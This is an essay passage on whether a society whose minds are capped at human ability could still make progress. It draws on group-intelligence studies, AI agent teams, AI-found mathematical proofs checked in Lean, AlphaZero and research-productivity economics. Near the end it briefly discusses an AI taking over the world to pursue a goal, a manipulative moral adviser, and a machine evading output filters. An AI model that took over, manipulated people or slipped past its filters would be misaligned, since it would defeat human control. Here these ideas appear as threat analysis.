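This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members and to that of its most intelligent member. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and when a few people did not dominate the conversation. If this is right, a capped society could become more capable by improving how its members work together.

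Other psychologists disputed the finding. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a single general factor. That year Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta also reported three studies in which members' IQs accounted for most of the differences between groups. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in 2021 by pooling 22 studies of more than 1,300 groups. They again found a general factor, and how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

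The pooled analysis is the largest of these, but some of its authors had proposed the idea it tested. The dispute matters less to the question of a ceiling than it first appears, because all the groups consisted of ordinary people doing tasks that ordinary people can do. Even if Woolley is entirely right, her results only compare human groups, none of which included anyone far above the human range. Bates and Gupta's result would be bad news for a society of average people, but a capped society could bring everyone up to the level of the ablest.

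### Chess, mathematics and ten-minute turns

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join in. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, playing whichever move got the most votes. After four months and 62 moves, Kasparov won, but he wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

Condorcet's theorem cannot explain why the World Team did so well. In a difficult position against Kasparov, a typical player picks the wrong move more often than the right one, so a simple vote among 50,000 of them should have gone badly. But a small panel of young players recommended moves, strong players analysed the position on public forums, and many voters followed their advice. Irina Krush, one of the panel, suggested an unusual tenth move that made the game far more complicated. Late in the game, her recommendation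 for one move did not appear in time, and the voters chose a move that lost quickly.

So the World Team's strength came mostly from a small number of able people and the arrangements for listening to them. Another 50,000 casual players would probably have made little difference. This was only one game, and some members of the team used chess computers, but it shows that a well-organised group can trouble an individual who would easily beat nearly all of its members.

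The Polymath Project is closer to scientific research. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to work together on a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about unavoidable patterns in large sets. Mathematicians already had a proof, but it relied on advanced techniques from another field, and Gowers wanted a more elementary one. He asked people to post small, half-formed ideas instead of working on them alone. Within 37 days, 27 people had posted about 800 substantial comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. The proof did succeed, and the group published it under a collective pseudonym.

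The group of twenty-seven was small, and two of its members, Gowers and Terence Tao, had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Some later Polymath projects ended without solving their problems.

The eighth project is the most informative, because individuals and a group took turns making progress. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known mathematician working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. Polymath members then tightened his argument wherever they could and brought the figure down to 4,680. Meanwhile, James Maynard, also working alone, found a different method that reduced it to 600. The group adopted his method and reached 246.

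The group was very good at improving existing methods, but both big new ideas came from individuals, Zhang and Maynard. (Tao found an approach similar to Maynard's at about the same time.) This fits Steiner's distinction between tasks where members' contributions add up and tasks where the result depends on the best member. Both men, however, are human, so a ceiling at the human maximum would have permitted them. The case shows that a capped society should let people work alone as well as together, but not that it would run out of people like Zhang.

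Other researchers have tried splitting problems much more finely. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, describe an experiment in autumn 2018 in which 103 programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in ten-minute shifts. Each programmer continued from the notes and code that earlier players had left, then handed them to someone new. One programmer working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per puzzle. The group spent a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four.

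On one puzzle, a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end of a chain of 41 people, because none of them had time to understand the program well enough to find it. A participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole ten minutes to read. He made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that he could do without understanding the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

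Goldhaber and Evans warn against concluding much from the low success rate, because the players were new to the format and too few for the number of puzzles, and nobody ran a rigorous comparison with people working alone. The ceiling also wouldn't impose a time limit like the relay's, since a capped person who lives indefinitely can read the whole document. But a capped person would be in much the same position as a programmer with ten minutes when faced with a truth that is apparent only to someone who holds a million facts in mind at once.

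Ought (2020), the research organisation behind the relay, then tested whether people could judge an argument that none of them saw in full. Experts read film reviews and made claims about them, some true and some false. They supported each claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations that might undermine it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The whole argument failed if the judges thought any step was probably invalid, so this was a weakest-member task.

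With the settings that worked best, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. People who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance, so dividing up the argument preserved some of the information in it. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and other reasonable settings reduced accuracy from 69 per cent to 55–59 per cent. Judges assessing the same step also disagreed widely.

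Judges often went wrong because each step looked reasonable on its own, so they didn't notice that a piece of evidence was missing. Some true claims were also hard to support in small pieces. For example, a review might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without calling it that, and no short quotation would convey the overall effect. Bostrom's opponents have to hope that few important truths are like this. Ought expected larger arguments with more steps to solve part of the problem, but that remains a prediction.

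### Teams of AI agents

It is hard to change how a group of people is organised while keeping everything else the same. It is easier with AI agents, programs that use a language model to work through a task in steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a final program joined up their results. In the other three, the agents reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both. Each team had the same overall computing budget as the single agent.

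Teams did best at financial analysis. Single agents scored 0.349 on average, and teams with a coordinator scored 0.631, an improvement of 80.8 per cent. One agent could look at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at operations, and the coordinator combined what they found.

The same kinds of team did badly in a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where an agent has to craft objects in the right order. Single agents scored 0.568, while the four kinds of team scored between 0.170 and 0.346. The agents in teams used their budget talking to one another. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did anything necessary.

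Organising agents into teams made almost no difference to performance on average across all the tasks (−0.3 per cent). Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there was less to gain and the overhead of coordination remained.

One result is especially encouraging for supporters of a ceiling. On the financial task, OpenAI's models averaged 0.465 working alone, while Google's averaged 0.280 alone and 0.740 in teams with a coordinator. Good organisation more than made up for a large gap in individual performance, at least when only the weaker models had it. OpenAI's models scored 0.79 in the same kind of team, which put them ahead again.

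Scientific research contains both kinds of work. Searching the literature or testing ten thousand compounds is easy to divide among many people, like financial analysis. A long argument in which each step depends on the previous one is more like crafting, and extra people may only get in the way. A capped society would do better to give such an argument to one person and let her take as long as she needs, which means relying on her lifespan rather than on the size of its population.

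All this evidence comes from teams of at most four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examined larger groups building web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) in groups of about eight. In larger groups, coordination took more tokens and each agent's total rose. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the work, and eight is unlikely to be the right number for every job. Human organisations get round similar limits by dividing into departments, so a billion researchers would presumably work in many small teams that seldom needed to talk to each other.

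Giving teams and individuals equal budgets is the fair way to decide which is the better use of money. It is a less fair test of what a large society can do, because conversation leaves a team with less of its budget for thinking, whereas a society with a billion researchers has labour to spare. With no limit on its budget, a sensible team need never do worse than its best member, since it can leave the task to her when that works best.

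### Two open problems for $300 each

The problems in those experiments had known answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of AI models on unsolved mathematical problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and 652 of those in the main catalogue were still open. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue, chose 68 conjectures that he considered both important and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step, so people needed to do little to recognise a right answer.

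The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Two successes against none could easily be luck, so repeated attempts are better evidence. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. The four other models tried each problem once, and all eight attempts failed. Even if each attempt had had a one-in-three chance of success, the chance of eight failures would have been only about 4 per cent. Astra does seem to be much better than the others on these two problems.

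The weaker models failed with the same budget, which opponents of a ceiling could take as a small example of what they fear, in which an abler mind reliably does what less able ones cannot. The test does not show whether the weaker models could succeed with a much larger budget, which is what would matter to a capped society. If a weaker model had a 1 per cent chance of solving one of these problems at each attempt, 300 attempts would cost about $90,000 and have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If its chance were zero, the money would be wasted. A single attempt cannot distinguish these cases, and Epoch AI spent its extra money only on Astra.

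More attempts helped Astra. With larger budgets and some changes to the set-up, it solved three more problems, two of them in only one of three attempts. All its attempts together cost more than $220,000. It failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, having tried each between two and five times.

Those failures turned out to be weak evidence that the problems were out of reach. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that mathematicians or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. At least five of the 17 must be among the 56 that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve. A better model, much more computing or both could explain the difference.

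The results also suggest that copies of one mind don't always repeat each other's attempts, though they overlap a good deal. Adamczewski and Bloom think, after a first look, that Astra's six solutions to one problem contain three distinct arguments, and that its four solutions to another also contain three. Its two solutions to a third problem seem essentially the same. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a similar pattern in an older model, GPT-5 Pro, on problems with known answers. Two runs each solved six problems, four of them the same, so together they solved eight.

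Equal budgets do not guarantee equal amounts of reasoning either. Astra costs about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so $300 buys about twice as much reasoning from Sol. Part of each budget also goes on writing the proof in Lean, which can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. One of the weaker models might have found the right approach but still scored zero because it ran out of money before it could write the proof in Lean.

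Human mathematicians have had a much larger budget than Astra. In 1931, when he was 18, Erdős posed one of the problems that Astra has solved, and he later called it perhaps his first serious problem. The question is how tightly one can pack a set of whole numbers if every selection from the set must have a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. Astra showed in 27 hours, for $405, that Erdős's conjecture about the limit was false. Its argument uses linear algebra, which mathematicians have known well throughout that period, and Bloom has already restated the argument in terms that he finds more natural. So people had failed for 95 years to find an argument that they were probably capable of finding.

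In each of these tests, somebody else had chosen the question. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems, and that in much of mathematics finding the right question is the harder part. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (the intermediate results on which a proof depends) is often much harder than proving them. A billion capped researchers might get through a list of good questions very quickly, but somebody would have to write the list, and nobody has yet tested whether numbers can make up for individual ability in choosing questions.

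## Can capped minds use discoveries they could not have made?

A capped society with a good list of questions could give it to machines, as Epoch AI did with Erdős's conjectures. The ceiling applies to people and to machines whose general ability exceeds the set level, so many tools would still be allowed. How much those tools could make up for what capped minds lack depends on whether people need help finding a result, checking it or understanding why it is true.

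Finding a result and checking it can be very different tasks. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the two factors. His audience could check them in minutes, and could have been just as certain if a machine had supplied them. But the multiplication did not explain why those numbers were the factors.

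### Why checking can be easier than finding

A fully detailed proof is a list of steps, each of which follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule. Suppose the rules allow ten moves at each point and a proof takes 100 steps. Someone searching blindly may have to try 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, while someone checking the finished proof has to check only 100 steps. Mathematicians search more selectively than this, but they still have to choose well at every step, whereas a checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rules.

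A proof assistant is software that does this checking. In Lean, a small part of the program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against basic logical axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The kernel doesn't generate mathematical ideas, so any plausible ceiling would allow it. With it, people can use proofs from a source far cleverer than they are without having to trust that source.

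The kernel does not check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose someone wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but the formal statement is only that there are infinitely many primes. The kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. People have to compare the formal statement with the intended one themselves, so they need to understand the question even if they never understand the proof.

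Checkers can also have faults. The security company Trail of Bits found a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026), and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The usual protection is to run a proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

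Checking a proof does not require understanding it. Quanta Magazine's *Lean Computer Program Confirms Peter Scholze Proof* (2021) describes how Scholze, a Fields medallist, was not certain that one of his own proofs was right because it was so complicated, and asked about putting it into Lean, a proof-checking program. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team that formalised the proof verified and even simplified it without fully understanding it. In 2026 dozens of Anthropic's AI agents took eleven days and 13 million lines of code to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant for the same task, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

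### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of mathematical results, in 372 groups, from an unreleased AI model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced something publishable on roughly one in eleven. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

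Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 by their estimate, so finding results is no longer the slow part of the work.

Checking them is much slower. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

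By late November about 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the unformalised proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. The Lean proofs also needed checking, since Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

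Many of the manuscripts are also hard to learn from. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. It also reports that Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant. Only one of the thirty had been formally verified.

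Few people today can read such papers, but a capped society with a billion researchers would have plenty who could. It could assign a separate team to each of the 372 groups for a century. If the difficulty is only a shortage of expert attention, more researchers and more time would solve it.

One result has already had that kind of attention. It concerns the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 proposal that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. This is equivalent to saying that a standard formula for the number of primes below *x* is never wrong by much more than √*x* log *x*. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which keeps the error below about *x*ᶜ for some fixed power *c* less than 1.

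According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), number theorists who worked through the proof found that it combined old concepts in a way nobody had thought of. Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new ones. It relied partly on techniques pioneered by two of its human readers, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn. This is good evidence that people can miss an idea for a very long time and still learn it within weeks once shown it.

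### A proof that nobody fully understands

A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed six weeks later, but it was less well understood. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese report from HeadTopics, dates the start of serious work to 6 October and the decisive step to 15 November. The proof is about 17.4 million lines of Lean. One independent checker accepted it in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes.

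The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers had accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

The communities also confirmed that Alpöge had proved the right statement. Number theorists had already written a formal version of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes their project. Checks with two tools showed that Alpöge's theorem matched that version exactly. So the result is about as secure as a mathematical result can be, and much more secure than the unformalised part of OpenAI's collection.

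Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by December whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The prize's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, and no journal had yet published a full account that people could read. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft explanation of the methods.

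Alpöge admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics involved. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His four-page note did not help other experts much. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, one expert says that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean proof is the only reason to take it seriously.

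Mathematicians can use the result without following all 17 million lines of the proof. Hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and their conclusions no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

But most mathematicians already believed the conclusion, so it was not the main thing they wanted. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao as saying that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should require new mathematics or a new connection between fields. It is too early to tell whether this proof contains such ideas in a form people can use elsewhere. Someone who read ten lines a minute for eight hours a day would need almost ten years to read it, and could still finish without seeing the main idea. A capped person who lives indefinitely has time to read it, but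 whether she can learn to grasp the main idea depends on whether people can compress the argument, as they have compressed many others.

The proof may not be an example of a discovery that capped minds could not have made. On the same day, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof of some 900 pages, which he had worked on for nearly twelve years without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, finds it credible, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). If Masullo is right, an unenhanced person was about to solve the problem anyway, and Claude only made the solution come sooner.

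Riemann could also state his hypothesis in 1859, so it is a poor test of cognitive closure. If a truth involves a concept that no capped mind can form, people can't compare its formal statement with what they wanted to know, because they never had the question in mind. A machine might certify thousands of such theorems, but its owners would not know which ones mattered.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

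Whether someone has really absorbed a machine's idea is hard to measure in mathematics but easier in chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that human players had missed, then tried to teach those ideas to people.

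Schut and colleagues began by looking for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept a concept only if this training helped the weaker version choose better moves in new positions, and the great majority failed this test. They also dropped concepts that human games could account for about as well as AlphaZero's own games.

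Four leading grandmasters then each solved a set of puzzles based on a few of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to examples, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time, by about 6 to 42 percentage points. The smallest gain amounts to about one more correct answer, because there were so few puzzles. The experiment also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised with ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the format.

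Go provides evidence from many more players. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chances of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after the program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same situation, and these were better than earlier new moves.

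Some of this improvement may come from memorised openings, and a program that grades players will give higher marks to those who have learned to play like programs. Programs are also not always right. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat the superhuman program KataGo in 14 of 15 games with a strategy that another computer had discovered. Still, after centuries of full-time study, professional Go players improved within a few years of seeing stronger play, though their brains had not changed.

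Both studies therefore suggest that good tools let a society use more ideas, because people can learn some ideas that they are very unlikely to find themselves. They don't show how many of a superior mind's ideas people could learn. Schut and colleagues discarded the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn, and those may include the ones that a grandmaster could not learn either.

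A board game is also close to the easiest possible case. The rules never change, the whole situation is visible, and a program can test an idea by playing another million games. A player who uses a bad idea loses, so the mistake shows. Grandmasters already have words for most of what matters on a chessboard.

In other sciences, results can also show whether a discovery works, though they take longer. For about seventy years, doctors prescribed aspirin because patients got better, without knowing how it worked. John Vane discovered the mechanism in 1971. A capped society could likewise test drugs designed by a machine without understanding the biology behind them. Ethics has no outcome equivalent to a won game or a recovered patient.

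### Accepting a moral conclusion on authority

Suppose a tool with an excellent record reported to a capped society that some ordinary practice was gravely wrong, for reasons its members could not understand. A proof assistant such as Lean could check whether the conclusion followed from the tool's premises, but not whether the premises were right. In population ethics, for example, Lean could verify both the totalist's and the critical-level theorist's calculations without bringing them closer to agreement.

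Philosophers who write about moral testimony discuss whether people should accept such conclusions. Alison Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. She asks a reliable friend instead of thinking about them herself. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

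Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but denies that she understands why. Someone who understood could explain the reasons in her own words and work out what they implied for similar cases, such as wearing leather. Hills thinks understanding matters because a good person responds to the reasons that make an act right, and an act has full moral worth only if the person does it for those reasons. Eleanor gives up meat because her friend said it was wrong, so on Hills's view her act lacks full moral worth.

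Hills's critics reply that deference is often the responsible choice. Karen Jones describes a man who wants to oppose sexism but is bad at recognising it, and so does better to trust the women around him. Paulina Sliwa points out that people regularly ask friends for moral advice, especially when they suspect their judgement is biased, and that nobody thinks worse of them for it.

David Enoch's argument is about the risk to other people. Suppose a judge would decide 70 of her next 100 cases justly on her own, and 90 if she followed a wiser colleague. If she uses her own judgement, 20 more people suffer an injustice so that she can act on reasons she understands. Enoch thinks she has no right to impose that risk on them.

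Enoch seems right to me about cases like the judge's, and his argument is even stronger for a capped society. Eleanor gives up an understanding she could have reached by thinking harder. If the reasons really are beyond capped minds, they must choose between a correct belief they do not understand and a mistaken one.

All this assumes that they know the adviser is reliable, and they may not. Sarah McGrath points out that people can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but have no independent way to check a supposed moral expert. They could ask the adviser about slavery or torture, where they are already confident of the answers. A perfect score would show that it agrees with them on questions they can judge, but a manipulative adviser could give the same answers. A forecaster's record is better evidence because people can keep checking her new predictions.

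The tool could instead try to teach people case by case until they saw the point for themselves, as the grandmasters did. That would answer Hills's objection. But a persuasive tool could make a false moral view seem just as obvious, and there would be no lost games to reveal the mistake. Wei Dai's worry about plausible-sounding arguments is especially relevant here.

If the tool is right and people obey it, the result could count as moral progress, since practices would improve. A slave whose owner frees him out of obedience to the tool is as free as any other freed slave. It is less certain that the improvement would last. People who don't know the reasons for a rule can't extend it to new cases or defend it against a clever critic, and they might follow the tool back to the old practice if somebody tampered with it.

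Most people today also learned from parents and teachers that slavery is wrong, and could explain only roughly why. But others in their society can explain it, and anyone who doubts it can ask them. Under a ceiling, there might be no person who could explain a discovery that capped minds could not have made.

### Tools that exceed the ceiling

The tools in these examples differ in how general they are. Lean's kernel only checks proofs and AlphaZero only plays board games, so both would fit on Toby Ord's list of safe, narrow tools. Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a general-purpose model, and a ceiling strict enough to serve its purpose might well forbid a version that capable.

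Some people have already read the proof as a warning. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined an AI that, asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long urged caution about AI, compared Alpöge's announcement to a private company saying it had produced a million tons of enriched uranium. Days later Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", which Common Dreams took as a reaction to the proof.

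*Understanding AI* raises the possibility that mathematical ability of this kind doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects, and that a machine might solve the hardest problems but still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, regulators could allow machines that excel at mathematics but little else. A capped society would then have most of what it needed in any field where people can check answers by proof or experiment.

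The other kinds of help seem to require more general ability. To explain a discovery, a tool has to work out what its audience knows and why they are confused. To advise on ethics, it would need to know a lot about human lives, foresee the consequences of institutions and persuade people who disagree with it. These are much the same skills someone would need to take over a society.

A government could try to build such a machine and limit its output, for example by accepting only proofs that a simple kernel can check. This would protect people from false theorems, but not from a machine that found another way to act. The government would also have created a mind above the ceiling, which the rule was supposed to prevent. Moral advice could not pass the filter, so to get any, the government would have to relax the filter for the kind of output that people are least able to check.

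## How fast science moves when researchers stop getting smarter

If a capped society keeps its machines below the ceiling, it has to rely on minds that never improve to do its research. The world has been in much the same position so far, since human brains have not noticeably changed over the period for which economists have records of research. The number of researchers has grown enormously in that time, so the records give some idea of how much extra researchers of roughly the same ability contribute.

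### More researchers for the same growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) measured research productivity, the growth rate of a technology or an economy divided by the number of researchers. For the American economy, it used growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantity of labour and machinery does not explain. It estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of male graduates, so less talented researchers, who earn less, count for less.

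By this measure, American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while economic growth has slowed somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

The national figures show the decline even though they include new technologies, which might have made up for older ones running out of improvements. The decline also appears within single technologies. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971 (Moore's law), but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers. Chicago Booth reports that the number of researchers working on corn and soybean yields rose almost 24-fold.

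| Area of research | Years for research productivity to halve |
|---|---|
| American economy | 13 |
| Computer chips | 10 |
| Corn yields | 7–11 |
| Soybean yields | 9–16 |
| New drugs | 20 |
| Deaths from heart disease | 10–19 |

The ranges come from different ways of counting research. Research productivity has not declined everywhere. For cotton, it rose by 1.3 per cent a year on one of the two measures, and in some cancer research it rose until the mid-1980s before falling. But Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, considers these results alongside evidence from other papers, and the general pattern is that improvements take more and more research.

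Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to using exponential growth as the benchmark. Chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add more than 32 million times as many transistors to a chip as the first one did. It is not surprising that this takes about twenty times as many people. Each researcher now adds over a million times as many transistors to a chip as a researcher did in the early 1970s.

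This is a fair point about chips, but the economy as a whole has done much worse. The estimates suggest that even improvements of a fixed absolute size have become harder to make across the economy.

Factors other than difficulty could also explain why more researchers produce no more growth. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the situation to a car that burns more fuel without accelerating, which may be climbing a steeper hill or driving with the handbrake on. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may be spending more on research that protects their market position. If bad incentives cause much of the decline in research productivity, a capped society could get more from the same researchers by improving its institutions.

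### The burden of knowledge

If discoveries are getting harder to make, one likely reason is that people make the easy ones first, which economists call fishing out. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) proposes another reason in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*. Researchers have to learn what their predecessors discovered before they can add to it, and this takes longer as discoveries accumulate.

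Researchers can study longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower field, which makes them depend on colleagues. Ted Hoff, for example, had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor. But neither knew how to turn their plan into a working chip, and according to a history that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

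Jones looked for both responses in American patents. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technological categories he examined. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields from one patent to the next. Among about 56,000 inventors whose birth dates he found, the age at first patent rose by about eight months per decade.

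*Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) found the same trend among Nobel laureates and great inventors, whose average age at the time of their great achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Jones estimates that they began active research at about 23 at the start of the century and at about 31 by its end, and they did not make up for the later start by being more productive in later life. Longer training seems to be the main cause. When the world wars interrupted people's training, they had to make up the lost time afterwards.

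A capped society of digital persons would escape much of this burden. A person who lives indefinitely can spend fifty years learning physics and still have time to use it, and her copies already know the physics. But years lost to training can explain only a small part of the fall in research productivity. Someone who works until 65 has 42 years of research if she starts at 23 and 34 if she starts at 31, about 19 per cent fewer. Even if those early years were worth several times as much as later ones, the loss would be far smaller than a 41-fold decline.

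Narrower expertise may matter more, and a long life only partly remedies it. A physicist with capped cognition could learn chemistry, then biology, then economics, but she might forget the physics along the way or be unable to think about all four at once. A larger memory would help her, but the ceiling might rule it out.

### The growth equation

Economists summarise these effects in an equation for how fast knowledge grows:

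dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ

- *A* is the level of knowledge, which economists measure by the productivity it makes possible, and dA/dt is how much it rises per year.
- *L* is the number of researchers.
- *θ* (theta) is a constant for how much a researcher achieves, other things being equal. The effect of individual ability on speed belongs here.
- *λ* (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress at any given moment. If it is less than 1, they make less than twice as much.
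- *φ* (phi) is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. If it is positive, earlier knowledge helps people make further improvements of a given size. If it is negative, such improvements get harder.

Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains that economists often use β = 1 − φ instead, which measures how quickly proportional improvements get harder to find. Dividing the equation by *A* gives the growth rate of knowledge:

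(dA/dt)/A = θ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is above zero, this rate falls as knowledge accumulates, unless the number of researchers rises to compensate. Assuming λ = 1, the American data imply a β of roughly 3. For computer chips, β is only about 0.2, which means earlier discoveries helped engineers a great deal.

Now suppose that the number of researchers stays constant. Let *A*₀ be the level of knowledge at the start and *g* its initial growth rate, so that g = θ L^λ A₀^(−β). Substituting this into the growth equation and multiplying both sides by A^(β−1) gives

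A^(β−1) dA/dt = g A₀^β

The left-hand side is the rate of change of A^β/β. So A^β rises by the same amount, βgA₀^β, every year, and after *t* years

A(t) = A₀ (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

With β = 3 and initial growth of 2 per cent a year, the growth of knowledge slows sharply but never stops. Knowledge doubles in 117 years, quadruples in 1,050 and reaches eight times its starting level in about 8,500. It rises 3.9-fold in the first 1,000 years, an increase that would have taken about 68 years if growth had stayed at 2 per cent, and 8.4-fold in 10,000 years.

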